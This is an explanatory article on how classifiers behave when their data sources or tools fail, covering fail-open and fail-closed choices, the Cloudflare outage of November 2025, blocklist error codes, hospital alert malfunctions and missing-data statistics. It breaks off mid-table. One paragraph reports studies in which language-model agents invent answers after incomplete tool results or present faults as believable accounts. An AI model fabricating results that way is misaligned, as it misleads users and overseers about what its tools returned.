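# How AI classifiers should behave when their data sources or tools fail

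## What is a classifier's degraded mode?

A classifier is a system that assigns a case to a category, or gives it a score that a threshold turns into a category. Banks use classifiers to stop fraudulent payments, email providers use them to catch spam, and some hospitals use them to rank patients by urgency. Most classifiers need information beyond the case itself, which they get from upstream sources. An upstream source is any feed, database, sensor, model or tool whose output the classifier relies on to make a decision. A classifier runs in degraded mode when it keeps classifying cases while one or more of those sources is missing, late, stale, partial or wrong.

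Suppose a customer sends money to a new payee. Before the bank releases the payment, its screening program looks up the customer in a watch-list database of people and companies whose payments the bank must stop or examine. The lookup normally takes a few hundredths of a second, but this time the query times out because no response arrives within the limit. The bank still doesn't know whether the customer is on the list, yet the payment is waiting and the program must pass something to the next step.

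A classifier can rarely wait longer for a slow call. In *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) describe the fraud screen at their employer, the payments company Trustly. The screen scores payments in near-real time using data from customers' banks. In their example, the whole response must take no more than 300 milliseconds. If each attempt is limited to 100 milliseconds, there is time for one call and two retries, and no time is left if all three time out. A longer limit makes each attempt more likely to succeed but leaves less time for another. The example concerns calls to the scoring model, but the same arithmetic applies to data lookups.

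Degraded mode is not rare. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write of Google's services that "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies." If a classifier draws on ten sources that fail independently, and each works 99% of the time, all ten work together only about 90% of the time, so the classifier handles roughly one case in ten in degraded mode. If each source works 99.9% of the time, the figure is about one in a hundred, which is still many payments for a large payment company.

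### From raw data to action

A verdict on a payment passes through several steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

A classifier that checks bank payments starts with raw data: the amount, the currency, the payee's name and the device. A new version of the bank's app might rename a field, or send the amount in cents where the old one sent euros. The classifier then uses lookups, such as a watch-list query and a request for the customer's recent transactions. These depend on machines that often belong to someone else.

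The program calculates further inputs, called features, from the raw data and the lookups. One feature might be the number of earlier payments to this payee. If a fault causes the transaction history to come back empty, that count is zero, just as it would be for a new payee.

The model then turns the inputs into a score, and it may itself fail. Of the four failures that Polleti and colleagues plan for, two involve data (absent or corrupted) and two involve the model service (unavailable or suddenly slow).

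A threshold converts the score into a category, such as "hold" for anything above 0.8. The threshold is also data, which the program may read from a central store of settings. If the program can't reach that store and uses a copy from last year, verdicts change even though every input is correct. In the last step, the bank releases, holds or refuses the payment. A correct "hold" has no effect if the message never reaches the system that moves the money.

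A failure can also change form before it reaches the classifier. Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* (2022) gives a simple example. Service A calls service B, which calls service C. When C fails, B gets an error or a timeout and sends A what it can, perhaps the last good value it stored or a fixed response that its designers chose in advance. If A is the classifier, it receives an ordinary-looking value instead of an error. It is therefore more useful to sort failures by what the classifier receives than by what broke.

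### Five kinds of input failure

| What the classifier receives | Everyday example | Is there a sign of failure? |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | A credit bureau's server returns "service unavailable" | Yes, provided the calling program passes it on |
| Nothing | A spam filter looks up a sender's reputation and gets an empty field | Sometimes; an empty result can also be a true one |
| Old data | A triage model reads a pulse from four hours ago because the monitor's feed has stopped | Only if the value carries a time and the program checks it |
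| Part of the data | A fraud screen requests 90 days of transactions and gets the first page of them | Only if the program can tell how many to expect |
| A well-formed wrong value | A patient's weight arrives in pounds in a field meant for kilograms | No |

The case in the second row is more troublesome than it looks. A watch-list search for an honest customer correctly returns an empty list, because no entry matches. A search that broke halfway can return the same empty list. Unless the database also returns a status ("search complete, no matches"), the receiving program cannot distinguish the two results. Many programs have no field for recording the difference anyway, so they record both "no match" and "no result" as zero.

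Tests on language-model agents (language models that call tools such as databases and web services) suggest that the form of a failure affects how they respond. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also acted as if there were a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which covered nine kinds of fault, incomplete results led to the most invented answers. A refusal of permission, by contrast, is hard to mistake for data.

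Even the first row of the table is less safe than it looks, because an error helps only if a person or program reads it. Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" for a service that is getting worse while its health checks still pass. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) adds the term "fail-plausible" for language-model systems that turn a fault into a believable account.

### The possible responses

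When the check cannot finish, the bank can fail open, which means letting the case through, so the payment goes out unscreened. It can also fail closed, which means blocking the payment. It can abstain by returning "cannot be determined" instead of a category, or refer the case to a person for decision. Finally, it can use a fallback, which is a substitute for the normal data, model, rule or person, such as yesterday's copy of the watch list or a second model trained without the missing input.

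These options overlap in practice. A fallback model still produces a score, which still needs a threshold. Abstaining does not by itself determine what happens to a payment, because another program reads the classifier's output. If that program releases every payment not labeled "hold", a classifier that abstains has in effect failed open. When a case is referred to a person, the system still has to hold or release the money until that person reviews it. If the designers never considered how the system should respond to a failure, its response is usually whatever the default value of an empty field leads to.

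A classifier sometimes has time to get more evidence before it decides. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which lowers the risk and may allow the system to recognise the object. Similarly, a payment classifier could hold a payment briefly and run another query. This works only where a delay does little harm.

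These definitions deliberately omit "fail-safe" because the term has two conflicting meanings. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, lists both and calls them "opposing design alternatives". In the first, "fail-safe" is a synonym for "fail-secure", meaning that the system stays secure when it fails, even if that damages something. In the second, the system protects data, property and life when it fails, even if that lets an intruder in. Shirey advises writers of internet documents not to use the word without defining it.

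In a power cut, an electric lock on a fire exit should release so that people can get out, while one on a vault should stay shut. An engineer could call either lock "fail-safe". The *fail safe* and *fail secure* entries in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, avoid this ambiguity by giving "fail safe" only the second meaning, but computer-security writers also use "fail-safe defaults" to mean refusing whatever nobody has expressly permitted. If a failed payment screen blocks every payment, the bank's controls stay intact but some customers miss their rent; if it releases every payment, those customers are spared but money may go to someone on the list. Which outcome is "safe" depends on whose harm one has in mind, so "fail open" and "fail closed" are better terms.

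### Model error and changing populations

Classifiers also make mistakes when every source works. The National Academies mention an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It could misclassify a complete and correct picture because of what it had learned. Gaps in the training data and human labelling errors have similar effects, and their report concludes that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. These are ordinary model errors, which repairing a data feed won't fix.

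Slow change in the population is a separate problem, because the model's inputs are still accurate. Statisticians use the term distribution shift when the cases a model handles in use differ from those in its training data. A typical example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. The scans are still good, but more of them are cases on which the model was always weak. The same thing happens to a payment screen when customers start paying in a new way. Its lookups still return correct data, but the patterns in the model fit fewer and fewer payments.

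Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, trace the failures of machine-learning models to a lack of reliability or robustness, both of which are properties of the model. Degraded mode starts outside the model, so a rough test for it is to restore the source and run the same case again. If the verdict changes from wrong to right, the input was at fault. If it stays wrong, either the model was at fault or conditions have changed since it was trained, and the remedy is a better model or fresher training data.

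The test is only rough, partly because nobody can rerun a case with the right value until somebody knows the first value was wrong. It can also be hard to tell a failure from a normal absence of data. A model may lack the same part of a scene because the camera cannot see round a corner, which is normal, or because there is mud on the lens, which is a failure. A long outage makes the distinction harder still, since after a few months without a feed, missing data is normal in the cases the classifier receives.

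### Graceful degradation, and why classifiers make it hard

Reliability engineers were dealing with failing parts long before machine-learning classifiers existed, and they aim for graceful degradation. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* defines this as a system continuing to work under high load, possibly with lower performance or accuracy, and returning to full function when the load falls. Under the current edition of AWS's *REL05-BP01*, a component whose dependency fails should likewise keep doing its core job with slightly old data, substitute data or no data. The engineer's task is to turn "hard" dependencies, whose failure stops the component, into "soft" ones, which the component can work without, where possible.

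The standard example is the front page of an online shop. It draws recommendations from one system, popular products from another and the status of orders from a third. If the recommendations fail, the page should still show the rest. AWS also treats deciding what to give up as partly a business decision, and suggests that a payment processor might put consistency ahead of availability, while a real-time application would do the reverse.

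Particle physics offers a stricter version. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, writes about the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, where losing one protection channel does not make operation simply "safe" or "unsafe". Let B be the set of protection functions in working order, and Ω(B) the set of states in which the machine may run. If B shrinks to a smaller set B′, then in general

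Ω(B′) ⊆ Ω(B),

so the operators may have to run with a weaker beam or lower magnet currents until the repair is done. Sakharov calls the relation schematic, since a substitute barrier can preserve some of the lost range. A payment screen could follow the same logic: without the watch list, the bank might still release small payments between long-standing customers and hold the rest.

But that logic requires the system to register that a protection has gone, and here a classifier is worse placed than either a shop's front page or an accelerator. A shopper can see that the recommendations are missing. A classifier merges all its inputs into one number, and it can return that number for almost any input. Take one of the simplest models in use, logistic regression, which computes the score s as

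s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)).

Each x is an input, each w is the weight that training gave it, and b is a constant. Let x₁ be the watch-list result, with 1 for a match and 0 for no match. If the lookup times out and the program fills in 0, w₁x₁ becomes 0, and s is the same as if the database had searched for the customer's name and not found it, because the formula cannot represent an unknown result. Larger models have the same problem unless their designers add an input that marks missing data or a rule that withholds the score.

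The National Academies recommend giving each machine-learning component a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but warn that such detectors are never perfect. A detector may miss a failed watch-list lookup that is recorded as a zero, because most customers are not on any watch list and zero is therefore one of the most familiar inputs the model receives.

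## Why do input failures pass unnoticed?

An input failure passes unnoticed when the value it produces could also have come from a working source, as when the watch-list lookup times out and is recorded as a zero. Programmers choose such defaults because the field needs a number and a crash would hold up every payment. Similarly, a missing exit record in a border database can mean that a traveller overstayed or that nobody recorded the departure.

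In November 2025, two versions of one company's software received the same bad file. One crashed, and people around the world saw error pages, while the other kept running and filled in a zero.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person, and website owners write rules that block or allow requests by score. The model takes its list of inputs from a "feature file". In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that it rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network because bot operators change tactics quickly.

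At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on the database used to build the feature file. They wanted queries to run under individual accounts instead of a shared one, so that they could set limits more precisely. The change also let each account see the descriptions of a second set of tables, which repeated the columns of the first. The program that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database, so the results now contained duplicates instead of one row per feature.

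The model used about 60 features, and the software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200. The bad file had more than 200. (Cloudflare's account also says the file doubled, which would make only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the rest of the increase.) The effect depended on which version of the proxy, the program that handles web traffic, each customer was using, because Cloudflare was partway through moving customers from an old version to a new one. On the new proxy, the oversized file caused an error that the code didn't handle, so the program crashed and visitors got an error page. The old proxy produced no errors, but it failed to calculate bot scores properly and gave all traffic a score of zero.

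Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot score* gives a range of 1 to 99, where 1 means almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 likely automated and 30 to 99 likely human. A score of 0 falls outside that range and means "not computed". Cloudflare's *Bot signals* lists the same meaning, and another Cloudflare documentation page adds that a zero doesn't indicate that a request is safe or human.

A rule that blocked every request scoring below 30 would have blocked every visitor, because 0 is less than 30. Cloudflare says that customers with rules against bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", but it gives no count. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone in, including bots. So whether a site failed closed or failed open depended on how its owner had written the rule, probably without thinking about outages.

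An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. Finding the cause took much longer, partly because the failure kept going away. Engineers were gradually introducing the new permissions across the database's machines, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated machine. As a result, the whole network repeatedly failed and recovered. This is unusual for an internal fault, and the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which is hosted entirely outside the company's network, also went down by coincidence, making an attack seem more likely. The failures became constant once every machine in the database had the new permissions.

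Outside measurements show the same pattern. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring business ThousandEyes, reports that the same test of the same service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. From about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, some customers sent visitors directly to their own servers. This restored their sites but left them without Cloudflare's bot screening and other services. Some didn't switch back until a day or more after the repair.

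At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy, even though that version also had the fault. Presumably this helped because a service that never uses the bot score isn't affected when the score is wrong. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was to blame. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30, though the last services didn't recover until 17:06.

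Cloudflare charts the outage by the number of error pages it served. The false zeros don't show up in that chart, because the proxy counts a request blocked by a customer's rule as handled normally. The failure in the company's email filter was even harder to notice. Mail still went through, but the filter lost access to a source of IP reputation data, which made spam detection less accurate, and some checks for newly registered domains didn't trigger. Cloudflare says it saw no critical effect on customers but doesn't say how much accuracy the filter lost.

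### Error codes that look like answers

Email filters had trouble with reputation data long before 2025. When a mail server receives a connection, it can look up the sender's internet address in a blocklist, a public database of known spammers. The lookup uses the domain name system, which normally turns website names into numerical addresses. The reply is a special address beginning with 127 if the sender is listed, and "no such domain" if not. This scheme has no obvious way to send a message such as "you have sent too many queries", so some blocklist operators send that as another address beginning with 127.

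The Spamhaus Project, which runs some of the best-known blocklists, limits free queries that arrive through large public name servers. It used to refuse some of them by answering "no such domain", which is also the answer for a sender who is not on the list. Every sender therefore appeared to be unlisted, and the filter let all of them through. Spamhaus says that many users didn't know their mail had no protection.

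Spamhaus therefore introduced explicit error codes. Its *Using our public mirrors* announced three for March 2021: one for a mistyped list name, one for a query through a public server and one for too many queries. The codes carry no information about the sender, but many mail servers treated any address in the reply as a listing and began to refuse legitimate mail. One administrator found his server bouncing messages from mailing lists. His log recorded the senders as listed under 127.255.255.254, the code for a query through a public server. An earlier Spamhaus notice had warned that software which couldn't distinguish the codes might treat every sender as listed, or every sender as not listed.

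Both replies meant that Spamhaus had refused the query, but the mail server treated the message as legitimate under the old scheme and as spam under the new one. The new scheme can lose a business a customer's order, but its failures are easier to notice, because people complain when their mail bounces, while hardly anyone notices that a filter has stopped catching spam.

A blocklist that closes down can cause the same trouble. Abusix, a competitor of Spamhaus, describes in *Blocked by Spamhaus* a convention in which a list that is shutting down answers every query with 127.0.0.1 to tell users to stop asking. Some mail systems don't recognise this signal and may reject all mail. Abusix prefers a response that only delays mail, because somebody investigates the delay and no messages are lost.

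The design is still in use. dnswl.org runs an allow-list, which vouches for good senders, and returns 127.0.0.255 to signal too many queries. Dimitris T. (2025), a mail administrator, reported in January that he was getting this code often, although his four servers received about 2,000 messages a day in total and the limit was 100,000 queries. His configuration gave the most credit to senders whose code ended in any number from 2 to 254. Because that range excluded 255, the error code earned senders no credit, and the filter only lost the allow-list's evidence. If the range had included 255, the filter would have treated the error code as a strong recommendation. Language models can make a similar mistake when they treat a tool's error message as an answer.

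### When a source changes its codes

A source that works perfectly can also cause a failure if its owners change what its values mean. Hospitals have documented this well for software rules that scan patients' records and remind doctors about tests and treatments. People write these rules by hand instead of training a model, but each rule still sorts patients into those who need a reminder and those who don't. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

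One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for at least a year without a thyroid test in the past year, the rule reminded the doctor to order one. The rule identified amiodarone by the hospital system's internal code, 40. In November 2009 somebody changed the code to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, and the rule treated them as if they weren't taking the drug. No reminders were missing at first, because none was due until a patient had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one replaced them. Wright discovered the fault in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear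 for several test patients while he was demonstrating the system. The team fixed it the next day.

The researchers estimated the size of each failure by fitting a trend line to the days when an alert had worked, adjusting for weekends, and comparing the result with the actual count.

| Alert | Cause | Effect on the number of alerts | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | 9,774 missing | More than three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
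| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers looked at graphs of every alert |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Many users complained at once |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Drug classification service failed | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

These figures count alerts, and the number of patients is smaller because one alert can appear many times for the same person.

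The lead-test failure involved another kind of default. Somebody, probably meaning to edit a different rule, had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking but left both values blank. The system evaluated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never apply. In the antiplatelet case, the hospital's system relied on an outside service to sort drugs into classes. After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to return an empty list for the antiplatelet class. An empty list is a valid reply, so the rule treated every heart patient as not taking aspirin or a similar drug, and recommended one even to patients who were already taking one.

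The two failures that removed alerts lasted for years, while the two that added alerts lasted for days or weeks. Four cases from one hospital can't establish a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that doctors notice a wrong alert more easily than a missing one. A reminder to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, which appeared after the software upgrade, is obviously a mistake, but a doctor who gets no reminder about a thyroid test has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

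*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported the same patterns across organisations and record systems, and updates to codes were among the recurring causes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine more cases, from several healthcare organisations, that involved the codes for how a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

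### Partial failures and averages

The amiodarone failure was hard to see partly because it affected only new patients. Many input failures likewise affect only some cases, such as one bank's customers, one version of an app or one region. An engineer who tests the system with a handful of cases will probably pick ones that work.

Overall totals are no more reliable. Suppose a bank's screen normally holds 2% of payments, and a data feed that covers 5% of payments fails in such a way that the screen holds none of them. The overall rate of holds becomes

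0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 0% = 1.9%.

On a day with 10,000 payments, the screen now holds about 190 instead of 200. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 14 in either direction (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so nobody could detect the fault from the day's total, even though the screen has stopped working for 500 payments. The total also changes with weekends and paydays, which makes the drop even harder to see.

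The hospital's figures show the same effect. The lead-test failure stopped every reminder for two-year-olds, about 208 alerts a day. The researchers estimated that the whole system would have produced about 381,000 alerts during the few days of the faulty upgrade if everything had worked. Against a total of that size, losing the reminders for two-year-olds is a change of well under 1%. The similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working throughout.

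Some faults don't change the average. If a program attaches each customer's transaction history to the wrong account, every input is wrong, but the mean, range and share of blanks stay the same because the overall set of values is the same.

Facebook downranks certain posts, including those from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation, so that fewer people see them. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on an internal report, engineers noticed in October 2021 that the news feed was promoting these posts instead. Views of the repeat offenders' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

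Facebook disputes how much this mattered. Its spokesman said it had detected problems with downranking on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He also told reporters, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), that the original story "vastly overstated what this bug was". Both accounts could be accurate, because a large rise in views for a small group of accounts can be a small change in a company-wide average, and a temporary surge can fail to show up in a long-term one. Facebook has said only that the cause was "a software bug". This may not have been an input failure, so the case is better evidence about intermittent faults than about data sources.

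### Who could notice?

Input failures can pass unnoticed because the obvious check, comparing a classifier's verdicts with what actually happened, often has to wait for the outcomes. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) gives a typical dispute window of one to three months and points out that by the time a bank has found and fixed such a problem, the fraud it let through could have bankrupted a small business. Refused payments are harder to learn from, because a payment that never happened can't turn out to be honest or fraudulent. The bank hears about a mistaken refusal only if the customer complains.

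Responsibility is also divided, and the people who change a source usually don't know everyone who relies on it. At the hospital, the staff who maintained drug codes worked separately from those who wrote the reminders. At Cloudflare, a project to improve database security broke a program that built inputs for a bot detector. Each change was reasonable in itself. The fault was an assumption in the program that connected the database to the model, so checking either one alone would not have revealed it.

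*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that collects data, trains models and puts them to use. It classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning, and by whether it came from the difficulty of running one system across many computers. Most had little to do with machine learning. A later talk by a Google engineer, *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), gives the shares as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". Its examples of ordinary causes include badly tested releases, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems.

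The study covers one pipeline at one company and classifies outages by cause, so it doesn't show how many of them were silent. Its main finding still helps to explain why people miss input failures. A data scientist who investigates worse predictions will naturally suspect the model, but the model may be working exactly as it did the week before. A database query without a filter caused Cloudflare's outage five years later, and it would have fitted into the larger part of Papasian and Underwood's list.

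McGlohon explains that without safeguards, a pipeline fault first produces bad models or no new models, then gradually worse predictions, and eventually a loss of users' trust. A developer who happens to be watching the quality figures may stop this process earlier. McGlohon's first of four recommendations is to "make failure obvious." *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) makes the related point that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to detect an incident.

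### The failures nobody found

All of this evidence comes from failures that somebody eventually noticed. Wright found the amiodarone fault because he chose that reminder for a demonstration. His team graphed all 201 active alerts only after that, and saw that the lead-test reminders had stopped for more than two years. If he had chosen a different example in February 2013, both faults might have gone undiscovered.

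Wright and colleagues also surveyed the chief medical information officers of American healthcare organisations, the physicians in charge of their clinical computer systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 reported problems after changes to codes or data fields. The sample is small, and the researchers say it isn't representative. Malfunctions had come to light through user reports for 24 of the respondents, while only six had found any by reviewing reports of how the alerts performed. Users report absurd alerts more reliably than missing ones, so the survey probably undercounts alerts that silently stopped. None of the respondents was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached a doctor.

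People who find a failure can't always find out how it happened. The hospital's staff kept a log of rule changes, but it contained no change to the lead-test rule after 2006. Few people knew that there was also an automatic audit log, and a software fault had left it too incomplete to reconstruct the edits. The researchers had to restore backup tapes from a month before the failure and a month after. They never learned why somebody had edited the rule.

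Public reports are skewed too, because companies are most likely to explain a failure that outsiders have already seen. If all of Cloudflare's customers had been on the old proxy, the same bad file would have produced zeros and no crashes. Some website owners would have blocked their visitors for a few hours and perhaps blamed their own rules. Cloudflare might have published no more than a short notice on its status page.

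An organisation's record of failures can understate the silent ones. Suppose an organisation has 100 failures that produce obvious errors and 100 silent ones that don't. If it finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, its list will contain 90 obvious failures and 10 silent ones, though the two are equally common. If it then improves its monitoring and finds half of the silent failures, its list will contain 50 of them, although its systems are no worse. A hospital or bank that reports few silent failures may therefore have reliable data sources, or it may not be looking for such failures.

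## What is the best prediction when an input is missing?

Suppose a bank's payment-screening program has correctly logged that its watch-list lookup failed. The payment still needs a risk score, and the other inputs carry information about it. The best available score is the average risk across the results the lookup could have returned, weighted by how likely each result is for a payment of this kind.

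Write Y for the outcome, X_o for the observed inputs and x for a possible value of the missing input. The rule is

P(Y | X_o) = Σₓ P(Y | X_o, x) · P(x | X_o),

where the sum runs over every possible x. Statisticians call this marginalisation, and it follows directly from the laws of probability. The second factor is easy to get wrong. It is the chance of x among cases with the same observed inputs, which can be very different from its chance among all cases.

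### The watch-list example

Suppose the bank handles 10,000 payments an hour and 1% of them are bad, meaning the bank would want to stop them. Its screen has two inputs. A behaviour flag marks payments as unusual, including 80% of bad payments and 10% of good ones. A watch-list search finds a match, or "hit", for 60% of bad payments and 0.2% of good ones. Within each group the two inputs are independent, so a bad payment with a flag is as likely to have a hit as a bad payment without one.

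In an hour the flag fires on 80 bad payments and 990 good ones. The watch list then divides them as follows.

| Flagged payments | Bad | Good | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds a hit | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| The search finds no hit | 32 | 988 | 3.1% |
| The list is unavailable | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |

A completed search that finds nothing lowers the risk of a flagged payment from 7.5% to 3.1%, because most bad payments would have produced a hit. A search that never finished hasn't ruled anything out, so the risk stays at 7.5%. The averaging rule gives the same figure, since about 4.7% of flagged payments produce a hit, and 0.047 × 96% + 0.953 × 3.1% is about 7.5%.

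A program that records a timeout as "no hit" therefore understates the risk by more than half. Over an hour without the list, its scores for the 1,070 flagged payments imply about 34 bad ones, when there are really 80. Unflagged payments have a risk of 0.22%, and the program scores them at 0.09%. If the bank holds every payment with a risk above 5%, it will release all the flagged payments during the outage. (Whether 5% is the right limit depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

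The prediction also depends on the weights. Only 0.8% of all payments produce a hit, and a program that used this figure as a weight instead of the 4.7% for flagged payments would calculate a risk of 3.9%.

### Why the value is missing

The 7.5% is correct only if the timeout gives no information about whether the payment is bad. Statisticians sort missing data into three types according to what the chance of a value being missing depends on.

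Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the values. If somebody cuts a network cable and every lookup fails for ten minutes, the affected payments are a representative sample of all payments, and 7.5% is the right score for the flagged ones.

Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on values that are still available. Suppose the bank sends flagged payments through a slower server, where more lookups time out. Among flagged payments, a timeout is still equally likely for hits and non-hits. The program still has access to the flag, so 7.5% is still right.

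Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. Suppose names that resemble an entry on the list take longer to compare, so 10% of searches that would have found a hit time out, compared with 1% of the others. Searches for about 15 flagged payments then time out each hour, and about five of those payments are bad. Their risk is 34% because a timeout makes a hit more likely.

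A model can either use that clue or ignore it. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) names the two options. The "missingness-unconditional" probability, P(Y | X_o), uses only the observed values, while the "missingness-conditional" probability, P(Y | X_o, M), also uses M, the record of which inputs are missing. For the slow comparisons, the unconditional probability is 7.5% and the conditional probability is 34%.

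Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to report her medicines, so a blank in that field is evidence of an injury. The mere presence of an answer is evidence against one.

The conditional probability uses more information, so it is more accurate as long as the reasons inputs go missing stay the same. It is also easier to learn, because a bank can count how many past payments with timed-out searches turned out to be bad. To learn the unconditional probability, the bank would need to know, or assume, what those searches would have found.

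This explains why some supposedly biased methods predict very well. Textbooks usually require data to be missing at random, because otherwise standard methods give biased estimates of how each variable relates to the outcome. But Catoire and colleagues show that, given enough data and a suitable model, a method can learn the conditional probability whatever the reason for the gaps. Even learning the unconditional probability requires a weaker assumption than the textbook one. They add that gaps can be informative about the outcome even when data are missing at random, so a model can't always safely ignore them.

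### Missingness shift

A model that learns from missing inputs relies on them continuing to be missing for the same reasons. Suppose doctors at a hospital order a blood test for half of their patients, generally those who look more ill. The tested patients have a 10% risk of a serious illness, and the untested ones have a 2% risk. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that a patient with no test result has a 2% risk, which is correct when the result is missing because the doctor didn't order the test.

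Then the link to the laboratory fails. Every patient now appears untested, so the model scores them all at 2%, although their average risk is 6%. Among 1,000 patients, the model predicts 20 serious illnesses when there are really 60. If the hospital's record of test orders survived the outage, it could make better predictions without the results by assigning 10% to patients whose doctors had ordered the test and 2% to the rest.

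The model can also overestimate the risk. If a bank's only past timeouts came from slow comparisons with similar names, its model has learned that a flagged payment with a timeout has a 34% risk. When the whole list goes down, the model assigns that risk to all 1,070 flagged payments, which implies about 360 bad payments an hour instead of 80.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) named this problem in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. In their definition, the complete inputs and the outcomes have the same joint distribution in training and in use, and only the process that removes values changes. They had encountered a version of it at an American healthcare provider, whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. The true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%, according to public-health data. Many people had probably got their vaccine at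 a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients' health.

The vaccination field had no code for "unknown", so a blank and a true "no" looked the same. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the data mark which values are missing, and the gaps are either completely random or depend only on inputs that are always present, the best predictor stays the same when the rate of missing data changes. They also prove that without those marks the best predictor changes, and the old one can do far worse than a constant guess. Marking the gaps doesn't solve the problem at the hospital with the blood test, because its doctors chose whom to test partly based on symptoms that the model never received.

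In one of their simulations, two inputs carried the same information. The first was missing 90% of the time in training and 10% in use, while the second was missing 10% of the time in training and 90% in use. Zeros replaced all missing values. A linear model trained on this data learned to rely on the second input. Its squared error in use was 1.259 times the variance of the outcome, compared with about 1 for always guessing the average. A linear model trained on labelled data from the new conditions scored 0.178.

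Zhou and colleagues also offer a correction that compares how often each input is non-zero in training and in use. If the share falls from 40% to 20%, half of the non-zero values have disappeared, and the designer can adjust the model to match without knowing how many were missing originally. The correction reduced the linear model's error to 0.186. A model made of many decision trees didn't need the correction in this simulation, but in a second simulation its error was 0.475, compared with 0.209 for the corrected linear model.

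The correction did less well on real patients. The researchers predicted deaths within 48 hours in the intensive-care units of two hospitals, training on one and testing on the other. They measured AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The uncorrected model scored 0.593 in one direction and 0.576 in the other, and the two versions of the correction scored lower, between 0.511 and 0.556. The correction's assumptions were likely false, because the hospitals probably differed in more than their missing data and doctors don't order tests at random. Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can therefore make a model worse.

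### Filling in a value

Programs can handle a missing input in several ways, which the watch-list example lets us compare exactly. The table shows the score each method gives a flagged payment while the whole list is down. The correct score is 7.5%. The first three rows assume a logistic regression that fits the example perfectly.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fill in "no hit" | 3.1% |
| Fill in the average hit rate of all payments (0.8%) | 3.3% |
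| Fill in the average hit rate of flagged payments (4.7%) | 4.2% |
| Score the payment with a hit and without, then take the weighted average | 7.5% |
| Use a model trained without the watch list | 7.5% |
| Use a model that learned from the slow-comparison timeouts | 34% |

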